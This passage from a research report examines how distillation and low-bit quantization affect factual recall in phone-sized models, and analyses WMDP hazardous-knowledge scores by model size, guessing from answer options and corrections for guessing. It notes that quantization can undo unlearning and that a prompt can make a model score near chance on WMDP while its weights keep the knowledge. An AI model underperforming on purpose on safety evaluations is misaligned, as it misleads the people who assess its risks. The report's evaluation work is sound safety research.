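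Hard distillation could add rare facts if a developer had the teacher write them out repeatedly, but it adds few if the teacher writes mostly reasoning. On-policy distillation with the reversed loss is the least likely to add facts, although a different loss can change that.

Neither He and colleagues nor Borkar and colleagues tested hazardous facts, and the two main kinds of distillation might not pass them on equally. When a student trains on text the teacher writes, a teacher that has learned to refuse dangerous requests would presumably pass on few hazardous details. In logit distillation, the teacher only assigns probabilities to existing text, so its refusals don't keep hazardous details from the student, and developers would have to filter the text itself.

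## What low-bit quantization does to factual recall

Distillation affects which facts a small model learns, and quantization can then impair its recall of some of them. The impairment is slight at 8 bits per weight and usually small at 4. It is probably much larger at 2 bits, the precision Apple chose for its 2025 phone model, though there is little direct evidence.

### From 16 bits to 2

Suppose one weight is 0.37 and its neighbor is 0.04. A common 16-bit format stores both almost exactly. At 4 bits, the levels available for storing a weight might run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. With a scaling factor of 0.4, Apple's four 2-bit levels are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

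| Bits per weight | Possible values | 0.37 becomes | 0.04 becomes | Size of 3 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.3701 | 0.0400 | 6 GB |
| 4 | 16 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.5 GB |
| 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.75 GB |

At 2 bits, the two weights become identical. Real files are somewhat larger than the sizes in the table because they also hold a scaling factor for each group of weights, and developers often store the vocabulary embeddings at higher precision. Apple used 4 bits for these embeddings. *ThinkBit* (2026) reports that models with the same nominal bit width can differ in size by up to 50%.

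Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model. The simplest method moves each weight to the nearest available value. Better methods, such as the widely used GPTQ, run sample text through the model and choose the rounded weights that change each layer's output least.

In quantization-aware training, by contrast, the model makes its predictions with rounded weights, while the training program keeps an unrounded copy of each one. If a weight of 0.37 should be slightly higher, training moves the copy to 0.38 and then 0.39, but the rounded value stays at 0.2 until the copy passes 0.4, when it jumps to 0.6. Meanwhile, other weights can shift to compensate for the rounding error. Between jumps, small changes to the copy don't affect the predictions, so the program calculates each adjustment as if the rounding weren't there.

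*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* reports that Apple's engineers trained the 2025 phone model this way using the same stages as for the unquantized model, but with fewer steps, and that training also adjusted the scaling factors. They then trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to repair some of the remaining damage. For Apple's larger server model, they compressed the finished weights to about 3.6 bits each and also used adapters.

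### Storage capacity at lower precision

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models that stored about 2 bits of facts per parameter at 16-bit precision, then quantized them with GPTQ. Capacity hardly changed at 8 bits but fell to 0.7 bits per parameter at 4 bits. At those rates, a phone with 1.5 GB to spare could store 3 billion bits of facts in a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, but only 2.1 billion in a 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that good 4-bit models might need quantization during training.

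*Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) tested that suggestion on similar invented biographies, using models with 2.5 to 50 million parameters. Its coarsest format allowed three values per weight (−1, 0 and 1, times a scaling factor), equivalent to 1.58 bits. It also compared the standard training schedule, which gradually shrinks the adjustments to the weights, with one that keeps them large until the last tenth of training. The table shows how much factual information the 25-million-parameter models stored, in bits per parameter.

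| Weight format | Rounding during training, standard schedule | Rounding during training, late slowdown | Rounding after training, best method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit (no rounding) | 1.72 | 1.64 | – |
| 8-bit | 1.59 | 1.68 | 1.71 |
| 4-bit | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.17 |
| 3-bit | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Three values | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

At 4 bits, rounding during training preserved about seven times as much factual knowledge as rounding afterward. Below 4 bits, rounding afterward left nothing measurable. The 0.17 figure is far below the 0.7 that Allen-Zhu and Li reported. The two studies used different models and settings, and the reason for the gap is unclear.

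The standard schedule probably exaggerates the loss for three-value weights. Models with these weights first learned many facts and then appeared to lose most of them. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced this to birth month alone. The models never learned to predict it, and their errors on it became enormous. Their other predictions barely changed, so it is uncertain how much knowledge they lost. The late slowdown largely avoided this problem and gives a better estimate. With it, 3-bit weights kept about half of full capacity and three-value weights about a quarter.

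The experiment did not include ordinary 2-bit weights, which allow four values. Their capacity should fall between those two results, at 0.4 to 0.9 bits per parameter. If that held at 3 billion parameters, a 2-bit model could store 150 to 340 megabytes of facts, about as much as a 16-bit model with 0.7 to 1.6 billion parameters. On the line Li fitted to his probes of obscure facts, the 2-bit model would score 5 to 10 percentage points below the 32% predicted for 3 billion parameters. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from models less than a hundredth of the size. By Gu and colleagues' knapsack argument, the model would lose the rarest facts first.

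Developers could easily miss this kind of loss. In the 2.5-million-parameter models, three-value weights cut capacity by a factor of 2.7 but raised perplexity, a standard measure of uncertainty about the next token, by a factor of only 1.4.

### Recall at 8 and 4 bits

Released models trained on ordinary text seem to lose much less factual recall at 4 bits than the models trained on biographies. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 9,696 factual questions to compare Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B with versions that other people had already quantized after training with GPTQ and two other methods.

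| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit, AWQ | 4-bit, bitsandbytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3% | 63.0% | 60.6% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.1% | 73.1% | 70.6% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 77.0% | 71.8% | 72.2% |

The 8-bit column gives the bitsandbytes results. With GPTQ at 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost 3 points, but Qwen2.5-14B fell to 25.2%. The other two 4-bit versions of the 14B model lost less than 3 points each, so that GPTQ file is probably faulty.

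Wang and colleagues conclude that smaller models within a family lose more, but their numbers barely support this. The 7B model lost 4.0% to 4.2% of its original score with the two methods in the table, and the 14B model lost 3.4% to 3.8%. Both models are also much larger than a typical phone model.

Wang and colleagues found that facts were generally more fragile where the original model's knowledge was already patchy. All the 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B still named every capital city correctly, but accuracy fell from 39% to between 32% and 34% on the names of people's mothers, and from 49% to between 39% and 46% on company chief executives. This is relevant to rare knowledge because a model's knowledge of less common facts is probably patchy, although the researchers did not sort the questions by how often each fact appears in training text.

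In some tests, quantization appeared to improve recall. On questions that combine two facts, such as naming the mother of a song's singer, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 4% at 16 bits to 20% with 4-bit AWQ. Wang and colleagues suggest that rounding noise may sometimes help, but rounding can't add facts to a model. The 16-bit Llama had also outscored both Qwen models on the simpler questions, so its 4% score is more likely due to trouble with the format of the two-fact questions than to missing knowledge.

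Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, studied how rounding Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits with GPTQ affects its recall of facts. The right answer often fell from being the most probable next token but usually stayed in the top five. Copying into the 4-bit model the 16-bit model's internal state at the last word of the question's subject often restored the answer. Much of what a 4-bit model fails to recall is therefore still stored in it, but more weakly.

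Zhou and colleagues also cite earlier work in which quantization restored knowledge that developers had tried to remove by unlearning. A likely reason is that unlearning may change weights only slightly. If it moves a weight from 0.37 to 0.36, quantization rounds both values to 0.4, and the change disappears.

A 4-bit model can hold a great deal of general knowledge. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) tested a 9 GB, 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B on 529,939 clues from 41 years of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It answered 67.0% correctly and did best on science, at 88%. It also answered 65% of the clues broadcast after its training data ended, so it was not just repeating clues it had seen.

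The team compared five 4-bit models, with files from 4.7 to 19 GB, on a sample of 1,384 clues, with more lenient scoring. Accuracy in the Qwen2.5 family rose from 59.7% with 7 billion parameters to 71.5% with 14 billion, then only to 73.9% with 32 billion. Size predicted accuracy poorly across families. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.9%, while Phi-3-14B, which Microsoft trained with more emphasis on reasoning than on trivia, scored 58.2%.

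Noever and McKee did not test the same models at 16 bits, so their results measure how much the 4-bit models know but not how much they lost through quantization. Quiz writers also choose facts that many viewers could know. Even the smallest of these files is about three times the size of a 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.

### Below 4 bits

Rounding a trained model to 2 bits with a standard method usually ruins it. When Zhou and colleagues did this to Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall fell to zero. The right answer dropped thousands of places in the model's ranking, and the model mostly produced words such as "the". Restoring the 16-bit model's internal state at the question's subject no longer helped, because the later layers could not use it.

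Models trained with rounding still work at such low precision, but they lose some abilities more than others. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, mixing 4-bit and three-value weights to average 2.79 or 1.88 bits per weight. They first trained each rounded model to match its 16-bit version's probabilities on existing text, then used on-policy distillation along with rewards for correct answers in mathematics and code. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's results on MMLU, the multiple-choice academic test, and on tests of mathematics (MATH-500) and programming (HumanEval).

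| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 55.5% | 54.4% | 67.1% |
| 2.79 bits, first stage | 44.5% | 19.6% | 41.5% |
| 2.79 bits, both stages | 43.2% | 45.6% | 59.1% |
| 1.88 bits, first stage | 39.6% | 8.2% | 24.4% |
| 1.88 bits, both stages | 40.3% | 24.2% | 45.1% |

After the first stage, reasoning had suffered more than knowledge. Small rounding errors build up over a long solution, and the models often repeated themselves until they ran out of space. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same loops at 2 bits, where they were much more common in an 8-billion-parameter model than in one with 32 billion. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared memorization, the application of knowledge, and reasoning in 293 quantized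 set-ups, and found that reasoning was the most sensitive to bit width. The analysis excluded 2-bit models because most scored close to chance.

Quantization therefore differs from reducing the number of parameters, which seems to remove rare facts before it weakens reasoning. But the second stage of training recovered much of the lost reasoning in Qwen3-1.7B while leaving its MMLU score almost unchanged. Tang and Yang found that on-policy distillation teaches skills much better than facts, which may explain the difference. The pattern was less clear in the 4-billion-parameter model at 1.88 bits. Its average on nine multiple-choice tests rose from 42.6% to 52.8% in the second stage, so some of its knowledge may have survived the rounding but remained unusable after the first stage.

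Low-bit quantization seems to damage specialist knowledge more than common sense. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (Malik, Devan and Mehra, 2026) describes converting Qwen3.5-0.8B to three-value weights and training a simple classifier to read the answers to MMLU questions from the model's internal state. The classifier got 43.8% right with the original model and 26.2% with the converted one, where guessing would give 25%. On ten easier tests, mostly of common sense and simple knowledge, the converted model kept a little under half of the original's lead over guessing or always choosing the most frequent answer.

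That comparison overstates the contrast because Malik and colleagues chose the ten tests on which the converted model clearly beat that baseline. They also trained the converted model with rounding on only 72 million tokens, so its losses are probably larger than those of a carefully trained phone model.

MMLU is a poor substitute for a test of rare facts because it shows the possible answers and requires some reasoning. No published study seems to measure how well a 2-bit phone-sized model recalls common and rare facts without answer options. Apple's 2025 phone model therefore uses the format least tested for factual recall. Running Li's seven tiers of questions on the same model at 16, 4 and 2 bits would provide much of the missing evidence.

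Any protection from quantization also depends on which files are available. People can download Gemma 4 at 16 bits and avoid the rounding losses. The losses matter more for a model like Apple's, because someone who copies it from a phone gets only the compressed weights.

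## Hazardous-knowledge scores by model size

Phone-sized models come much closer to large ones on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark for hazardous knowledge, than on Li's obscure facts. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3 models' scores on WMDP's biology questions rose from about 55% with 1 billion parameters to about 85% with 405 billion, a gain of 11 or 12 points for each tenfold increase in size.

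Other teams have tested many more models, using two methods. In the letter method, a program checks which of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability as the next token, and counts that as its answer. The model can't reason first or refuse. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) reports such scores for roughly 70 general-purpose models, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports them in chemistry for recent open models. In the written method, the model writes an answer, sometimes after long reasoning, and a program extracts the letter. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) use this method.

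Scores from the two methods seem roughly comparable when the model doesn't reason first. Llama 3 8B got 72.9% in biology and 52.2% in chemistry by the letter method, while the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B got 71.6% and 53.2% by the written method. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) isn't listed under either method because its scoring is unclear, but its biology scores for two models that Shanghai AI Lab also tested differ from the lab's by less than 2 points.

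The table gives percentages of correct answers, where guessing would yield 25%. Sizes are total parameters, in billions.

| Model | Size | Released | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber | Method | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.5 | Feb 2024 | 43.1 | 27.7 | 31.5 | letter | *Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 | Sep 2023 | 52.8 | 32.8 | 32.8 | letter | *Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* |
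| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 1.8 | Feb 2024 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 34.9 | letter | *Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* |
| Gemma 2B | 2.5 | Feb 2024 | 46.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | letter | *Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 | Dec 2023 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 37.6 | letter | *Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | Sep 2024 | 62.3 | – | 39.5 | unclear | *TRIAGE* |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 | Apr 2024 | 67.8 | 50.5 | 45.2 | letter | *Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* |
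| Qwen1.5-4B | 4 | Feb 2024 | 59.1 | 43.1 | 37.9 | letter | *Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | Jul 2023 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 35.1 | letter | *Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | Sep 2024 | 73.5 | 53.7 | – | written | Shanghai AI Lab |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | Apr 2024 | 72.9 | 52.2 | 47.7 | letter | *Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 8 | Apr 2025 | 77.0 | 54.7 | – | written | Shanghai AI Lab |
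| Qwen1.5-32B | 32 | Apr 2024 | 76.2 | 53.7 | 49.6 | letter | *Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | Apr 2025 | 81.5 | – | 60.1 | unclear | *TRIAGE* |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 | Jul 2023 | 66.7 | 44.9 | 41.3 | letter | *Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 | Apr 2024 | 80.0 | 62.3 | 53.9 | letter | *Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 110 | Apr 2024 | 78.3 | 58.3 | 54.6 | letter | *Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* |
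| gpt-oss-120b | 120 | Aug 2025 | 86.3 | 73.3 | 61.4 | written | Meta |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | Apr 2025 | 86.4 | 76.5 | 70.5 | written | Meta |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | Jul 2024 | 85.1 | 69.4 | – | written | Shanghai AI Lab |
| Qwen3-Coder | 480 | Jul 2025 | 83.2 | 65.9 | 69.0 | written | Meta |
| Beam | 501 | Nov 2026 | – | 62.4 | – | letter | Reflection AI |

Small differences between scores mean little. Meta reports 95% intervals of about ±2 points in biology and cybersecurity, and more than ±4 in chemistry, which has the fewest questions. Minor changes in training can also shift scores. A version of Phi-3-mini adapted for longer prompts scored 3.7 points lower in biology and 4.7 lower in cybersecurity than the version in the table.

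### Points gained per tenfold increase in size

The Qwen1.5 family provides the best evidence on the effect of size, because Alibaba released eight dense chat models within about three months and one team tested them all the same way. The first row below comes from a linear fit of those eight scores against the logarithm of model size. The other rows each compare only two models.

| Family | Sizes (billions) | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber |
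| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5 to 110 | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| Llama 2 | 7 to 70 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Llama 3 | 8 to 70 | 8 | 11 | 7 |

The Qwen1.5 slope in biology is close to the 16 points Li found for harmless obscure facts, but the two scales differ so much that the match is probably a coincidence.

A straight line also fits biology badly. Qwen1.5 gained 31 points between 1.8 and 32 billion parameters, or about 25 per tenfold increase, but only 2 points from 32 to 110 billion, where the line predicts 9. Llama 3.1 levels off similarly in Shanghai AI Lab's tests, scoring 71.6% with 8 billion parameters, 83.2% with 70 billion, and 85.1% with 405 billion. Most of the gain in biology therefore comes in models small enough to run on a phone or a good laptop, and going beyond about 70 billion parameters adds little to the score.

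On WMDP, a sparse model that uses only a small share of its stored parameters at a time seems to score about as well as a dense model half its total size. This matters for sparse phone models such as Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced. *Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* includes a sparse Qwen1.5 model that stores 14 billion parameters and uses 2.7 billion. It scored 63.8% in biology, 46.8% in chemistry and 40.8% in cybersecurity. The dense 7-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 62.1%, 44.4% and 42.3%, and the dense 14-billion-parameter model scored 68.7%, 47.3% and 46.7%. Two sparse DeepSeek models, which store about 16 billion parameters and use under 3 billion, scored about as well as DeepSeek's dense 7-billion-parameter model, though not consistently across subjects. Apple's less flexible design may do somewhat worse.

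### Newer models of the same size

Li found almost no improvement over time in how many obscure facts a model of a given size knows, but WMDP scores did improve, at least for a while. Llama 3 8B, released only nine months after Llama 2 7B, scored 13 to 18 points higher in all three subjects. Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's phone-sized Phi-3-mini also both beat Llama 2 70B in every subject, though Phi-3-mini has less than a fifteenth as many parameters.

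The jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3 may come from the larger amount of training text. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2, so a fact that appeared a few times in Llama 2's training text may have appeared often enough in Llama 3's for the model to learn it. If so, many WMDP questions concern facts that are uncommon but not rare. Leaked questions can't explain the jump, because Llama 3's training text ended in 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

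The choice of training text also seems to matter. Phi-2 scored 14 points higher in biology than Gemma 2B, which is almost the same size and which Google released two months later. Microsoft trained the Phi models on heavily filtered web pages and synthetic, textbook-like material. This would suit a benchmark of academic biology, but it apparently doesn't help with trivia, since a Phi-3 model did poorly on *Jeopardy!* clues.

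Training a finished model further on biomedical text had much less effect. BioMistral-7B, a version of Mistral 7B trained further on biomedical papers, scored 64.9% in biology, compared with 63.0% for Mistral 7B itself. OpenBioLLM, a biomedical version of Llama 3, scored slightly below the original at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Most biomedical text is unrelated to what WMDP covers, so a more targeted collection might do better. Still, these results are consistent with the modest gains that Doll and colleagues found in German medicine.

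Since then, biology and chemistry scores have risen more slowly among models of the same size. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B scored 3.5 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B in biology and 1 point higher in chemistry. At 32 billion parameters, the gains between the same two generations were 2.2 points in biology and 0.5 in chemistry. The slowdown in biology may be partly because scores are approaching the highest that any model reaches, about 88%.

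Reflection AI's Beam got practically the same chemistry score as Llama 3 70B, although it has seven times as many parameters and is two and a half years newer. This is puzzling because chemistry scores are still far from any ceiling. The other models in Reflection AI's comparison ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. The company probably didn't filter out chemistry deliberately, since it describes filters aimed at individual harms as something for future models. The letter method may put Beam at a disadvantage because it gave the model no chance to reason before answering, which its developers had trained it heavily to do.

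### How the three subjects differ

Reasoning before answering helps in chemistry but hardly at all in biology. Shanghai AI Lab tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and QwQ-32B, which Alibaba made by training Qwen2.5 to reason.

| Comparison | Gain in biology | Gain in chemistry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on rather than off | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on rather than off | 0.5 | 6.9 |
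| QwQ-32B over Qwen2.5-32B | 1.5 | 9.8 |

This is probably because a model can work out some chemistry answers from general principles but has to recall most biology answers. That suggests reasoning skill can't replace stored facts, at least for the kind of biology in this benchmark. It also means that chemistry scores from the two methods aren't comparable for models that reason.

Small models score lower in cybersecurity than in biology, and large models have more room to improve. Qwen1.5's cybersecurity score rose 5 points between 32 and 110 billion parameters, about as much as the fitted line predicts, while its biology score barely rose. Recent progress at a fixed size has also been faster in cybersecurity. Qwen3-32B scored 10.5 points higher than Qwen1.5-32B in cybersecurity and 5.3 points higher in biology, though the scoring methods may differ.

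A phone-sized model lags further behind a much larger one in cybersecurity than in biology. After correction for guessing, Llama 3.2 3B scores about 50% in biology and 19% in cybersecurity. Llama 4 Maverick, with over a hundred times as many parameters, scores about 82% and 61%. The small model's score is roughly three fifths of the large one's in biology but only a third in cybersecurity.

Small models' lower cybersecurity scores don't seem to result from weak programming ability. CodeLlama 70B, a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained on code, scored 44.5% in cybersecurity, slightly less than Phi-3-mini. Qwen3-Coder likewise scored no higher than Llama 4 Maverick, a general-purpose model. Most of the questions apparently test knowledge of security, which a model can lack even if it writes code well, so the scores are poor evidence about whether a model could carry out an attack.

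### Current phone models and developers' own results

Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3-mini are the models in the table most like those phones run now, but they date from 2024. Scores on MMLU Pro, an academic test, give a rough estimate of how Google's Gemma 4 E2B would do on WMDP biology. E2B scores 60.0% on MMLU Pro when it reasons first. In Shanghai AI Lab's experiments, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score on that test by about 17 points. If E2B benefits as much, it would get about 43% without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B got a little more, 48.0%, and scored 71.6% on WMDP biology, so E2B would probably score in the 60s. This estimate could easily be off by several points, because a model's strengths vary by subject.

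Reflection AI and Meta have both published WMDP scores for their own models, but these models are far too large for a phone. Meta's Code World Model has 32 billion parameters and scored 78.1% in biology, 64.6% in chemistry and 63.6% in cybersecurity. Both companies used the scores mainly to argue that releasing their model would add little risk because other open models already know as much. Nearly any phone-sized model would pass this comparison, since much larger open models are already available. The comparison also doesn't measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has. For example, Reflection AI describes the 62.4% scored by its model Beam as a sign of "limited WMDP-related capabilities", but after correcting for guesses, that score corresponds to knowing half of the answers.

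Shanghai AI Lab draws a much more worrying conclusion. Two experts working without outside resources scored 60.5% in biology and 43.3% in chemistry. Every model it tested, the smallest with 7 billion parameters, scored higher, and the lab concludes that hazardous biological knowledge could be readily accessible to threat actors of all skill levels. Phi-3-mini also scores above both baselines. But a broad multiple-choice test favors a language model, which is trained on a little text from every part of a field, over an expert who knows one part well. Two people are also a very small sample. The result is better evidence that the biology questions have become too easy to tell models apart than that a phone-sized model has an expert's knowledge.

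### What a high score from a tiny model means

Phi-1.5 has only 1.3 billion parameters but scored 52.8% in biology, which is the score expected from recalling 37% of the answers and guessing the rest at random. It may have learned that much specialist biology. Alternatively, the questions may cover common knowledge, or their wording may help a model guess.

There is good evidence that common knowledge accounts for part of the score. Pan and Wang note that the material in WMDP overlaps substantially with the text developers ordinarily use to train models. Llama 3.2 3B also scored higher on WMDP's supposedly hazardous biology questions (62.3%) than on the ordinary academic questions in MMLU (55.3%), which also have four options each. Qwen3-32B scored about the same on both.

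In cybersecurity, common knowledge could explain nearly the whole score of many small models. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a manual review in which 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions (16%) were judged not to test dangerous knowledge. These tended to be the more basic questions. A model that knew only those answers and guessed the rest would score about 37%, though the small sample means the figure could be anywhere from 33% to 42%. Gemma 2B, Phi-2, Qwen1.5-4B and Llama 3.2 3B all scored in that range. Among the phone-sized models in the table, only Phi-3-mini scored clearly above it. The scores within the range are therefore not evidence of dangerous knowledge, but they don't prove its absence either, because the small models surely miss some of the basic questions and know some of the others.

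It is harder to rule out that Phi-1.5 guessed the biology answers from the wording of the questions. General skill at multiple-choice tests should raise scores in every subject, yet the model scored only 32.8% in both chemistry and cybersecurity. If guessing explains its biology score, the wording of the biology questions must contain more clues to the answers than the wording of the others.

Low scores can also mislead. One experiment in *Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* prompted models not to answer correctly. Qwen1.5-7B's biology score fell from 62.1% to 27.2%, close to chance, but its weights were unchanged, so someone with a copy of the model could get around this by using a different prompt.

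Within a family, biology scores rise steadily with model size, and reasoning improves them only slightly, which suggests that stored knowledge explains much of the score. But larger models may also be better at spotting clues in the wording. Separating the two explanations requires asking the same questions without the answer options.

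## Recognising an answer versus recalling it

A multiple-choice test measures recognition, which means picking the right answer from a list of options. Someone who asks a phone-sized model for a fact usually has no options to give it, so the model needs recall, which means producing the answer without them. Recognition scores can therefore overstate what a user could learn from the model, because the options make the answer easier to guess. A model also sometimes fails to produce a fact stored in its weights, so recall scores can understate what the weights contain.

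### Guessing from the options

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. This method requires no knowledge of biology and can be used without reading the question. It probably works because question writers add qualifications to the right answer to make it strictly true.

This helps explain why the tiny Phi-1.5 did much better in biology than in the other two subjects. Its biology score of 52.8% is only 7 points above the rule's score.

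O'Brien and colleagues also gave three larger models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right answer 55% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51% and OLMo 2 32B 50%. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's score, because its training data ended three months before WMDP came out. All three models picked the right answer on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their successes had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 180, so the options for some questions evidently contain much stronger clues than others.

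Other benchmarks have the same weakness. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports that models shown only the options beat a simple baseline in 11 of 12 tests, and that larger models tended to do better. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained the phone-sized Qwen3-4B to pick answers from the options alone. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, compared with 23% without the training. A small model can therefore exploit clues in the options, but it may not use them fully without such training.

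A model that answers correctly without seeing the question can also be using real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of answer choices that include Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is probably about recycling, which requires knowing something about the items. Some of the 405 WMDP questions may be guessable only by a model that already knows biology.

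### Two corrected versions of the biology test

O'Brien and colleagues made two versions of the test that are harder to guess. The first drops the 405 questions that all three models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. One can calculate from the published scores that the three models get between 27% and 34% of the remaining questions right when shown only the options. That is close to chance, partly because the team removed the questions that all three had guessed correctly.

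The second version has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. A program gives the model only the question, calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The team dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above". Guessing still yields 25%, because there are four possible answers.

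The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each format. The first two models are the team's own, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the others are released chat models.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 other questions | 1,076 questions, options scored separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered model | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Strictly filtered model | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | about 25 |
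| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9 | 85.7 | 53.7 | 38.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66.4 | 87.7 | 56.5 | 45.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.6 | 87.2 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

The filtered model was trained on almost no text about dual-use biology, yet it scores 40% in the ordinary format. Clues and general knowledge of biology can therefore account for much of a score at that level.

Gemma 3 4B, the only phone-sized model in the table, loses the largest share of its score when the program scores the options separately. It beats the unfiltered model by 11 points in the ordinary format but by less than 2 points with separate scoring. It keeps a third of its lead over chance, while the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters keep between 45% and 56% of theirs. Multiple choice may overstate the knowledge of phone-sized models more than that of larger ones, although a single small model is weak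 evidence.

Neither version requires the model to write an answer, so neither measures recall. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B competition mathematics problems in different formats and measured how well the results in each format agreed with whether the model's own written answers were right. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26 and separate scoring only 0.07. Mathematics puts separate scoring at a disadvantage, because the model has no room to work out the answer. Still, Gemma's 38.1% is a poor guide to how many of these questions it could answer in conversation.

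A better method is to have the model write its own answer and a second model compare it with the correct one. The second model's judgments agreed almost perfectly with the true result (0.97), even when it had only 1.7 billion parameters. Chandak and colleagues found that scores on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, dropped by over 20% without the multiple-choice options.

More than half the questions in GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro had to be discarded because they were too vague without the answer options or had several right answers. O'Brien and colleagues discarded only 15% of WMDP's biology questions, so some of the drop in scores on their second version may come from vague questions rather than missing knowledge.

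### Correcting a score for guessing

The usual correction for guessing assumes that a model gets 25% of its guesses right. If clues raise that rate to g, a model that knows a share k of the answers has an expected score s of

s = k + (1 − k)g

which rearranges to

k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

A score of 55% is about what the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, gets in biology. If the model guesses blindly, g is 25% and k is 0.30/0.75, or 40%. If it guesses as well as the longest-answer rule, g is 46% and k is 0.09/0.54, or about 17%. The filtered model's score suggests a value in between:

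| Basis for the guessing rate | Guessing rate (g) | Share of answers known (k) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind guessing | 25% | 40% |
| Score of the strictly filtered model | 40% | 25% |
| Always picking the longest answer | 46% | 17% |

The formula assumes that a model either has learned an answer or has no information about it, that it never gets a learned answer wrong, and that guessing would work equally well on learned and unlearned questions. If the questions with strong clues are also the easiest, the model will have learned many of their answers, and its guesses on the remaining questions will succeed at a rate below g.

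The 46% rate is probably too high for very small models. Qwen1.5-0.5B scored 43.1% in biology, so that rate would imply a negative share of known answers. The 40% rate may also be too high, because the filtered model presumably retains a few of the answers. For a 1-billion-parameter model that scores 55%, the true share is probably between 17% and 40%.

Even a perfect correction would only estimate how much the model knows. As Reflection AI notes about WMDP's chemistry questions, a forced-choice score doesn't show whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation.

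### Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model that fails to recall a fact may never have stored it, or may have stored it but failed to retrieve it in response to that question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) separated these two failures. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each, and had 13 models answer every question eight times, both with and without reasoning first.

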